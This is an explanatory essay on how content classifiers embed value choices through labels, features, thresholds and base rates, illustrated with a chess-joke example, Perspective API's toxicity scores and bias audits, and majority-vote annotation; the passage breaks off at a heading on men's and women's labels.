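# Implicit value choices in content classifiers: features, weights, training data and explanations

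## How a content classifier turns a post into a decision

A content classifier is a program that assigns content to a category, usually by giving it a score. Social networks use classifiers to find posts, comments, images and videos that break their rules. Companies that build language models use them to choose training text and to check the messages that pass through a finished chatbot. ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, describes the basic decision in moderation as "take down/leave up", to which a platform can add milder steps such as showing a post to fewer people. Large platforms rely heavily on these tools. Facebook has reported that automated tools, rather than user reports, found 97% of the content the company removed as hate speech (Chowdhury, *Automated Content Moderation*).

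The people who build a classifier choose what information it uses, which examples it learns from, how much each kind of mistake matters and at what score the platform acts. These choices favour some people over others, and they often create implicit norms, which are standards that a system enforces in effect although nobody wrote them down as rules. The easiest way to see where these norms come from is to follow a single post through the process.

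Suppose a platform has the rule "Do not threaten other people with violence", and a user writes, "I'm going to kill you at chess on Saturday, Grandad."

### From a rule to a score

The concept a classifier is meant to measure is called its construct. Here the construct is the concept named in the rule, a threat of violence. A learning program needs examples, so the team collects 2,000 posts and pays people, called annotators, to label each one as violating or acceptable. Where annotators disagree, the majority's answer usually becomes the label. The posts, the labels and the procedure that produced them are the operationalisation of the construct, which means they stand in for "threat" from then on. The team will also test the finished classifier against labels of the same kind, so the test won't reveal whether the labels have drifted away from the rule.

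Even a careful team has to make many choices at this stage. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe how they built an early moderation system at OpenAI. Their scheme classifies "I will kill you" as violence, though they concede that the same sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. One of their sexual content categories covers acts that could be illegal in real life, and they explain in a footnote that they mostly had United States law in mind. They found that vague instructions made annotators rely on their own judgment, so they held regular sessions on disputed cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. This makes labels more consistent, but it also makes the in-house auditors' reading the standard, because the quality checks treated the auditors' labels as correct and scored the annotators' labels against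 them.

The classifier's inputs are called features, which are pieces of information about a post. Suppose the team picks three by hand: whether the post contains a violent verb, whether it addresses somebody as "you", and whether it contains a word for a game or sport. Training gives each feature a weight, a number that sets how much it counts in the score. In this invented example, a violent verb adds 2.0, "you" adds 1.5, a game word subtracts 2.5, and every post starts from −2.0. The chess post has all three features, so its total is −2.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.0. A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, turns a total $t$ into a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.27. If the platform removes posts that score above 0.5, the chess post stays up.

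The weight of −2.5 for game words comes from the labelled examples. In naive Bayes, one of the simplest learning methods, a feature's weight is the logarithm of a ratio: the odds of finding the feature in a violating example, divided by the odds of finding it in an acceptable one. Suppose half of the 2,000 examples violate the rule, and game words appear in 20 of the 1,000 violating posts and 200 of the 1,000 acceptable ones. The odds are 20/980 and 200/800, and the logarithm of their ratio is about −2.5. Now suppose the rule was the same, but the annotators had been told to judge the words and ignore the tone, and had labelled 80 of those 200 playful posts as threats. Only 4% of the labels would change, but the odds would become 100/980 and 120/800, and the weight would shrink to about −0.4. The chess post would then total 1.1 and score 0.75, and the platform would remove it. The other two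 weights would rise as well, since jokes of this kind also contain "kill" and "you", so 0.75 is if anything too low.

Dropping a feature can have the same effect. Suppose an engineer deletes the list of game words because it is tedious to maintain in forty languages. With the other numbers unchanged, the chess post totals 1.5 and scores 0.82. "I'm going to kill you on Saturday" gets the same score, because the two remaining features are the same for both posts. The platform will therefore treat the joke and the threat alike wherever it sets its cut-off.

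A neural network, the kind of classifier in common use now, has no such list. It converts the whole text into long rows of numbers and passes them through many layers of weights, which training adjusts together until the outputs fit the labels. Its features are whatever combinations of numbers helped to predict the labels during training. They are spread over a very large number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), so an engineer cannot find the one for "game word". The OpenAI system worked like this, and early versions of it scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Because there was no single weight to correct, Markov and colleagues added to the training data. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group of people, which made a hateful example, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made a safe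 one. After they added 69,000 of these examples, the system's average score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure where 1 is perfect, and they reported that the bias eased to some degree.

### The threshold and the price of a mistake

A score has no effect until somebody picks a threshold, the score at which the system acts. The system may then flag acceptable content (a false positive) or miss violating content (a false negative). The labels or the policy determine which content counts as acceptable or violating.

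Let $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ stand for how bad each mistake is, in any common unit, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Let $p$ be the probability that a post violates the rule. Removing the post is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so removal has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving it up has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Removal is the cheaper option when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

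$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the chess post stays up even when the classifier trained on the relabelled examples scores it 0.75. If a missed violation is four times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 0.2, and even the first classifier's score of 0.27 is enough to take the post down.

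Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, even if no one has worked it out. Elkan points out that standard learning methods, which aim for accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. A team that keeps this default in effect treats removing a harmless post and leaving a threat online as equally bad.

*An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content". The filters would also focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and Meta would act on less severe ones only after a user reported them. A platform can raise its confidence threshold without changing its written rules. To use invented figures again, raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 quadruples the weight the platform implicitly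 gives to a wrongful removal relative to a missed violation.

The formula rests on two assumptions that fit content poorly. One is that every mistake of a given kind does the same amount of harm. Ling and Sheng say they assume this for simplicity, while Elkan notes that the harm can differ from case to case. For example, approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of that payment. Posts surely differ at least as much. Wrongly removing a post that warns friends about a violent ex-partner may do far more harm than wrongly removing a chess joke.

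The other assumption is that $p$ is a probability, so that among posts scored 0.8, about eighty in a hundred do violate the rule. A classifier for which this holds is calibrated, but it may be calibrated for one source of posts and not for another. The invented classifier learned from a set in which half the examples were threats. That share might suit a queue of posts that users have reported. Suppose the platform then runs the classifier on all posts, of which only one in a thousand is a threat. Elkan shows how to correct for such a change in the base rate (the share of violating posts in the whole), provided that the posts within each category look the same as before. A score of 0.75 meant odds of three to one in the queue. In the full stream the odds shrink by a factor of 999, and the true probability is about 0.3%. If nobody makes the correction and the platform keeps acting at 0.5,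 it treats a missed threat as 999 times as bad as a wrongful removal. I doubt many people would defend that ratio for a chess joke, but the platform can apply it without anyone having proposed it.

 

Ling and Sheng state as a general rule that doubling the share of violating examples in the training set has the same effect as doubling the penalty for a false negative. The mix of training examples is therefore another way to set the penalty for a mistake, and it is much less visible than the threshold. Elkan advised, at least for the learning methods he examined, training on the examples as they come and applying the penalties openly afterwards.

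When violations are rare, even a seemingly accurate classifier can flag mostly acceptable posts. Suppose 0.1% of a million posts violate the rule, and a classifier catches 90% of violations and flags only 1% of acceptable posts. It correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 violating posts, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that violate the rule, is 900/10,890, or about 8%. Some violations are even rarer. In a sample of what users typed into OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of cases and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At the second rate, the same classifier would have a precision of about 1.5%.

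Whether 8% precision is tolerable again depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, the platform should switch the filter off, since leaving everything up produces 1,000 mistakes and removing every flagged post produces 10,090. Removing the whole batch makes sense only if a missed violation is more than about eleven times as bad as a wrongful removal. A platform can reasonably set a lower threshold for human review than for removal, because a false positive sent to review takes up only a few minutes of somebody's time. Facebook's 97% figure doesn't help with these decisions, because it is the share of removals that began with an automated tool and is compatible with any level of precision.

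### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We ask for more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Since accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, Rudner concluded, so is making ethical judgments. The threshold formula puts this argument in numerical form. The hypothesis is "this post is a threat", and the two costs express how serious each mistake would be.

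The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that it arises well before the final verdict, when scientists choose a method, describe their data and interpret the results. In one of her examples, which is closely relevant to labelling, pathologists read the same slides of rat liver at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The slides came from a study of rats dosed with dioxin, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. In 1990 a contractor organised a reading by seven pathologists at the request of the paper industry. They could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted, and four votes out of seven were enough to decide.

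A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless risks leaving the public underprotected, while calling them all cancerous risks imposing needless costs on industry. An annotator labeling a borderline post has the same problem on a smaller scale. Douglas also remarks that scientists mostly take their significance level from the custom of their field or from their software. Many classifier thresholds of 0.5 are presumably chosen the same way.

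*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Suppose a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child and a veterinarian wants to give it to a monkey. The physician needs to be surer than the veterinarian that the batch is safe, so if the scientist simply accepts or rejects it, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. If the scientist reports a probability instead, each of them can weigh the consequences and decide. On this view, the decision still requires value judgments, but the people who act make them.

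Leaving the value judgement to whoever uses the score works rather well for the threshold. A company that sells scores can let its customers set their own thresholds, so a chess site and a forum for victims of stalking can choose different ones. Jeffrey's example even counts against setting one threshold for all of a platform's communities, since that is like holding a vaccine to the same standard whether it is meant for a child or a monkey.

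Jeffrey's physician and veterinarian mean the same thing by "live virus", but a classifier's maker reports, at best, the probability that certain annotators under certain instructions would have called a post a threat. Relabeling eighty jokes raises the reported figure for the chess post from 0.27 to 0.75, and a customer who receives only the figure cannot tell which meaning of "threat" it reflects. Nor can the customer restore a feature that the maker left out. Without the game words, the joke and the threat get the same score, so the customer cannot separate them by weighing the consequences of each decision. Letting the customer set the threshold therefore still leaves the choice of labels and features to the maker.

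Rudner had anticipated the reply about probabilities and argued more broadly that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that they might be fatal. The labels and inputs are enough to make the case against the classifier's maker without Rudner's regress.

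Johnson argues that values enter the design of learning programs, as well as their data and the decisions people base on them. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg thinks one common argument for this conclusion is too quick. Data never single out one conclusion, so designers must add assumptions, but they can add one simply because they believe it is true of the subject. A team does this when it includes game words because they help to tell jokes from threats. Sterkenburg still accepts that practical considerations, such as computing cost and convenience, always enter somewhere. The engineer who deleted the word list to save on upkeep acted on such a consideration, to the disadvantage of people who joke about chess.

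### Value choices and plain errors

Meta made a deliberate value choice when it decided to require more confidence before removal, and it acknowledged that it was trading one kind of mistake for another. Keeping the default of 0.5 and using a half-and-half training set are also value choices, but a team can make them without noticing. Rudner warned against making value decisions this way, "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". He thought that ignoring them brought a scientist no closer to objectivity.

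The "black women." case looks different because OpenAI's own scheme lists neutral references to a group as acceptable. That makes it a technical error, and a useful test for one is whether the result violates the makers' written standard. The chess joke doesn't meet this test, since "Do not threaten other people with violence" can be read to cover it or not. The instruction to ignore tone settled the question without anyone asking the people who wrote the rule.

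A technical error can also come to involve value choices over time. It may fall on one group much more than on others, and once the makers know this, they make a value choice when they decide whether to launch anyway and how much to spend on a repair. The remedy depends on the type of problem. An error needs to be fixed, an unnoticed choice needs someone to make it properly, and a deliberate choice needs to be disputed with whoever made it. The chess player is told only that the post broke the rule on threats, and would need the labelling instructions, the make-up of the training data and the threshold to know which remedy to ask for.

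## Perspective API and the meaning of a toxicity score

Perspective API is a free service that scores the toxicity of text. A website sends it a comment, receives a number between 0 and 1, and decides what to do with high-scoring comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the service in February 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak load at 500 million requests a day. The New York Times and El País have used it in their comment sections, and a large body of academic work depends on it. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026.

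*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the world of video games. The women described relentless attempts to silence them, and Jigsaw concluded that abuse makes people give up on conversations. It built its public definition of toxicity around that effect. A comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also likely to drive people out of the discussion. Jigsaw deliberately and openly chose to value keeping people in a conversation over a commenter's freedom to be unpleasant.

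### Two versions of one definition

The people who labelled the training data used a different definition. Jigsaw hired them through Crowdflower, a marketplace for small online tasks. According to Rieder and Skop, the labellers' instructions counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave" the conversation or stop sharing a view. A comment must meet both conditions under the public definition but only one under the instructions, which also weaken "likely" to "somewhat likely".

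Three invented comments from a Wikipedia talk page, where editors discuss an article, show how the public definition of toxicity differs from the annotators' instructions. The first is "That's a daft way to sort a table, but thanks for fixing the dates." This is a little rude, but nobody will leave over it. The second is "Please read all forty pages of the archive before you post here again." This is polite, but a newcomer may well give up. The third is "Only an idiot would write that. Go away." Only the third comment is toxic under the public definition, but an annotator who follows the instructions can label all three as toxic.

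Suppose that, of 1,000 comments, 100 are rude and 60 are likely to drive somebody away, with 40 counted in both groups. The public definition requires both conditions and covers 40 comments, while the instructions require either one and cover 100 + 60 − 40 = 120. A site owner who installs the filter after reading the definition would then enforce a norm that covers three times as many comments as the definition does. The real gap is hard to measure because a toxicity label doesn't show which condition the annotator had in mind.

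In a 2025 experiment cited by Hartmann and colleagues, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds and found that those people then spent less time there. The same comment can drive some readers away and keep others reading. Jigsaw may have assumed that rude comments drive people away, which would make the two versions nearly equivalent, but the experiment is evidence against that assumption.

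The New York Times also gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, and Jigsaw used the moderators' tags to build a second set of scores for qualities such as "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". A former community editor told Rieder and Skop that moderators had rejected most comments under a single tag, "inflammatory", and that they would have used finer tags if they had known what the tags were for. Other news outlets have since used the "likely to reject" score to promote high-quality discussion, in effect applying the Times's moderation standards to their own comments.

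### What a score of 0.7 means

At least ten annotators rated each comment in the original crowd-labelled data on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw combined their answers into one label. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, a score of this kind predicts about a 70% chance that any one reader will object to it. The score therefore estimates the share of readers who would object, not how badly the comment would hurt them. A mild swear word that nine in ten readers find rude should score higher than a remark that three in ten find deeply hurtful.

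This fits poorly with the purpose of the service. Suppose the three readers belong to the group that the remark is about, and all three leave. Jigsaw set out to prevent this, yet the remark scores 0.3 and passes almost any filter. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) objected that Perspective presents majority opinion as if it were toxicity. They wrote 250 test sentences, most of them examples of veiled harm such as blackmail, stereotyping and sexual harassment. Perspective gave 0.23 to a remark that someone looks good in a dress and "probably even better with it off", while the three researchers gave it 0.85.

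That result doesn't measure how often Perspective misses such remarks in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote most of the sentences specifically to get low scores and supplied the human ratings themselves. Their hypothesis that majority voting is the cause is plausible, but they didn't check whether most annotators would have let the remarks pass.

The scores also have a base-rate problem like the one described in the previous section. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments in which half were toxic. In real comment sections, the share is smaller. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used Wikipedia test data in which 9.6% of comments were toxic. If a score of 0.7 were an exact probability on the balanced set, it would mean odds of 7 to 3. On the Wikipedia comments, those odds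 shrink by a factor of 0.904/0.096, or about 9.4, and the probability falls to about 20%. If a site deleted comments with this score because they were "70% toxic", about four in five of the deleted comments would not be toxic.

A customer can correct for this by moving the threshold, but that doesn't change what the score measures. Gervais and colleagues, whose work Hartmann and colleagues summarise, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of political incivility. The best result at any threshold was 0.33 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of uncivil tweets found.

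### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Dixon and colleagues, who all worked at Jigsaw, studied models trained on 127,820 Wikipedia talk page comments. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Part of the explanation is that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

Suppose there are 100,000 comments and 9.6% of them are toxic, as in the test data. Then 9,600 are toxic, and 3% of those, or 288, contain "gay". In the whole set 500 comments contain it. So about 58% of the comments with the word are toxic, six times the average. The same calculation for other words in the dataset gives very different results:

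| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

Treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity fits these labels better than ignoring the word, so the models learned to do so. The naive Bayes method from the chess example would give the word a weight of about 2.6, more than the invented classifier gave to a violent verb. The other words in "I am a gay man" carry little information about toxicity, so this weight would largely determine the score. Jigsaw's models were neural networks and could in principle have learned to tell an insult from a self-description, but the data contained too few harmless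 uses of the word for them to learn this.

According to Jigsaw's own account, which *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) summarises, most of the labels were correct in context, and the bias arose because gay people receive abuse on Wikipedia and Jigsaw trained on the comments without adjusting for this. The bias therefore did not require any annotator to believe that "gay" is an insult. It made it harder for people who were already frequent targets of insults to mention who they were. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), a later Jigsaw paper, lists other possible sources of such bias, including the make-up of the user population and annotators' prejudices.

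The live service had the same fault. Jiang and Vosoughi reproduce scores from August 2017: "I am a man" got 0.20, "I am a woman" 0.42, "I am a gay man" 0.57, "I am a black man" 0.80 and "I am a gay black woman" 0.87. In Jigsaw slides hosted by the conference organiser Data Council, an announcement that the Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today scores 0.82. The word counts don't fully explain these scores. "Black" was only slightly more common in toxic Wikipedia comments than in the rest, yet it raised the score more than "gay" did. Jigsaw trained the live service partly on private data, so the word-frequency explanation that works for "gay" can't be checked for "black".

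#### The repair

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms. For the terms with the worst imbalance, they added harmless text until the share of toxic examples matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the models were sensitive to length. The added text was 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which the team assumed to be harmless. A check of 1,000 examples found that 99.5% were. To test whether extra data of any kind would help, they also trained a control version with 4,620 randomly chosen article passages. They trained each version ten times.

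To test the result, they filled templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]" with identity terms, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Each gap is the sum of the differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate, so lower is better.

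| Measure | Original | Random control | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Ranking accuracy on identity sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Gaps in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Gaps in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The repair removed 29% of the gap in false positives with almost no loss in general performance. The control shows that this improvement came from the choice of passages. A team that looked only at performance on ordinary comments (the first row) might never notice the problem, because the biased and repaired models perform almost equally well there.

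The repair also involves choices. Someone wrote the list of 51 terms by hand, and it does not help groups it leaves out, as Rieder and Skop point out. Dixon and colleagues hoped to do without a hand-made list in future. The added examples also came from an encyclopaedia, so they can teach a model that "gay" is harmless in formal prose, but people talk about themselves quite differently in comment threads.

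Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased score from an unfair use of it. If a model scores comments containing "gay" too high, a site that deletes high-scoring comments will silence people who use the word. A site that reviews every comment before publishing it, starting with the highest scores, will publish those people's comments sooner than everyone else's. If the site reviews comments in batches and publishes each batch together, the same bias may harm no one.

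### What later audits found

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in 2021 with HateCheck, a set of short sentences that each check one ability. According to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), Perspective had fewer failures than the academic models in the test and showed no systematic bias against particular groups. It still had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use for themselves) and counter-speech (speech that challenges hateful remarks, often by repeating them). Simple statements of identity, like those in Jigsaw's templates, were apparently no longer the main difficulty.

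Drag queens' tweets are a harder test because they often contain affectionate insults and reclaimed slurs. Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) audited such tweets, and *Lost in Moderation* summarises their finding as systematic over-moderation of LGBTQIA+ communities and of counter-speech. Perspective receives only the text, so "hey, bitch" gets the same score whether a drag queen is greeting a friend or a stranger is abusing her. Rieder and Skop point out that a classifier could also consider the surrounding thread, other users' reports or the author's earlier comments. The annotators saw comments without the surrounding conversation as well, so their labels could not have taught the model to use context even if it had received any. Talas and Hutchings found in 2023 that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation.

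Privacy is one reason to leave context out. Hartmann and colleagues want a successor to Perspective that takes into account who is speaking to whom, but they concede that it would need more personal data about authors and their targets, who are often the people with the most to lose from a leak. Leaving out the speaker's identity protects that person's data, but it also removes the information that would show the joke isn't toxic.

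Swearing was another strong signal. Jiang and Vosoughi scored tweets from a sample of users in 2020 and read those with the highest scores. "Oh shit! Is that a spider web?" scored 0.91. A tweet that called immigrants "illegals" and "INVADERS" scored 0.47, and one that used a racial slur for a Black congresswoman scored 0.34. Tweets with features of African American English also scored higher, which later experiments with annotators help to explain. The audit's comparisons between groups are shaky because paid annotators guessed users' race and age from their profiles, but the individual scores do not depend on those guesses. Piedras and colleagues tested a newer version of the service, which rated all 18 of their harmless sentences with swear words as toxic.

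#### Languages

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) found that Perspective tends to score German text as more toxic than its English translation. German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, compared with 0.012 for their English translations. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a site that removed everything above 0.7, the threshold Jigsaw recommended, would have taken down about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Italian tweets kept nearly the same scores when translated into English, which suggests that the gap is not simply due to translation softening insults. When the team translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German.

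By the test in the previous section, this looks like a technical error, since Jigsaw has no standard under which German is ruder than English. A handful of values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which also suggests a malfunction in the model. Nogara and colleagues ruled out umlauts and particular words as the cause, but could get no further without access to the model.

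Perspective's scores can also be too low. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi, while the same insult scored 0.97 in English. A site that used one threshold for all languages would therefore flag too many German comments and miss this insult in Hindi.

#### Commercial rivals

*Lost in Moderation* compares Perspective with moderation services from Amazon, Google's cloud division, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2024, the team ran more than five million queries using four collections of hateful and harmless text. All five services missed much implicit hate speech, which avoids slurs and often doesn't name the group it targets. They also over-flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and harmless content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. The services still often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate, seven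 years after the "I am a gay man" example.

On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written sentences in which the hate is mostly implicit, Perspective and Google's cloud service had similar accuracy (61.6% and 62.7%) but made different mistakes. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless sentences and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, while Google's cloud service wrongly flagged 39.1% and missed 35.5%. A customer who compared only their accuracy would see little difference between a filter that lets most implicit hate through and one that takes down about two in five harmless sentences. Part of the difference in mistakes comes from the choice of threshold. Perspective was much better at ranking hateful sentences above harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences, though it would also have flagged some more harmless ones.

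Perspective did far better on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw itself had published. It missed 20.9% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the rest. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when a test set's labels come from the same annotation scheme as the training data, a good result shows only that the model has learned the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity.

### Retraining without notice

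Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not stay on an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark of about 100,000 text prompts. The benchmark's creators had scored the prompts before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%.

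Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01 ("semen" is Indonesian for cement), and the score for the opening of a definition of arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Several of the prompts whose scores rose contained obscenities that the old model had missed. Because slang changes, a toxicity classifier that was never updated would become steadily worse.

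Users' thresholds stayed the same when Perspective's scores changed. The benchmark originally contained 25,000 sequences with scores of 0.75 or more, and after rescoring it contained 5,228. A website that removed everything scoring 0.75 or more would have deleted about a fifth as many sequences as before, without anyone there deciding to be more lenient. Jigsaw ran an announcement group but said that it could not notify users of every update, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain some of the largest shifts. If a commenter wants to dispute an old removal, the score behind it may no longer exist. The changes also affected researchers who used Perspective to grade language models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored one well-known ranking of 37 models, one model moved from 35th place to 23rd although its text had not changed.

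### Why outsiders could not find the causes

Anyone with access to Perspective could measure a disparity by comparing the scores of two sets of sentences that differ in one respect, such as the language or an identity word. To find the cause, a researcher has to change the suspected cause and see whether the disparity goes away. Dixon and colleagues could do this for "gay" because they had the training comments and could retrain the model with 4,620 more passages. Nogara and colleagues could not run such a test because they had only the texts they sent and the scores they got back.

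Hartmann and colleagues give at least three possible explanations for the higher scores for African American English. The annotators may have misread the dialect, the instructions may have led them to label it as rude, or the sample may have contained mostly hostile examples of it. These problems would call for different annotators, different instructions and different data, respectively, but outsiders can't tell them apart. Hartmann and colleagues say that Jigsaw left the annotation process undocumented. This is a little harsh, because *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public dataset of more than 100,000 comments, includes individual annotators' labels and some demographic data about them. But Jigsaw also trained the live service on private data in many languages, and outsiders have nothing comparable for those labels.

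Jigsaw still disclosed more than its competitors. It published its training method, reported the "I am a gay man" failure and acknowledged that its fix was only partial, then ran a public competition to reduce the bias further. It released individual annotations as well as combined labels. It advised customers against fully automatic removal and against using scores to judge a person's character. Hartmann and colleagues credit this openness and warn that the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than its closed rivals, for which no comparable evidence exists. The HateCheck results suggest that Perspective was better than many academic models.

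Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective is closing because AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen and Jigsaw's mission has changed. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and nobody will be able to repeat those papers' measurements after the closure. The researchers have therefore published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets and asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. Others can use the archive to keep measuring disparities in the old scores, but they would need the models and guidelines to look for causes.

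Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will remain in use after the service ends. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

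## Whose judgments train the classifier: experiments with annotators

Suppose a platform asks three people to label posts "remove" or "keep" and uses the majority's answer. Ana votes to remove any post that contains an insult, Ben any post with a slur, and Carla any post with a threat. A post that contains only one of these, such as a threat, gets one vote for removal and is labeled "keep". Only posts that contain at least two of the three are labeled "remove". A classifier trained on these labels will learn that rule, although none of the annotators holds it.

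Majority vote is also much more lenient than any of the three annotators. Suppose insults, slurs and threats each appear in 100 of 1,000 posts, independently of one another. Each annotator objects to only one of these and would remove 100 posts, but a majority vote would remove only 28. Of the 100 posts with a threat, 81 contain neither an insult nor a slur and would stay up. If one objection were enough for removal, the platform would take down 271 posts.

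This is an instance of a known problem in judgment aggregation, the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to connected questions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a court in which three judges must hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges think the contract was valid and two think the defendant broke it, but only one judge believes both. The court finds the defendant liable if it votes on each issue separately, but not if it votes directly on the verdict.

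The three annotators get into the same difficulty over a post that contains an insult and a slur:

| | Are insults a ground for removal? | Are slurs a ground for removal? | Remove this post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | yes |
| Carla | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | yes |

The platform removes the post, but a majority of annotators rejects each ground for removing it. If the person who wrote it asks why, the platform can't give a reason that most annotators support.

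List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every consistent combination of opinions, give each person equal influence, treat every question alike and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers, so a group has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can let one person decide, as OpenAI did when it treated its auditors' labels as correct. It can vote on the grounds first and derive the verdict from them, which is roughly how a written policy works. Or it can act only when far more than half agree and leave the other cases open, for example by sending them to a human reviewer.

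Majority voting works when annotators differ only in how strict they are. Suppose we can order them from lenient to strict, so that everyone who would remove a given post is stricter than everyone who would keep it. With an odd number of annotators, the majority's answers always match those of the middle annotator, so at least one person holds the resulting norm. It therefore matters a good deal whether real annotators differ in strictness or in what they object to.

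### Men's labels and women's labels

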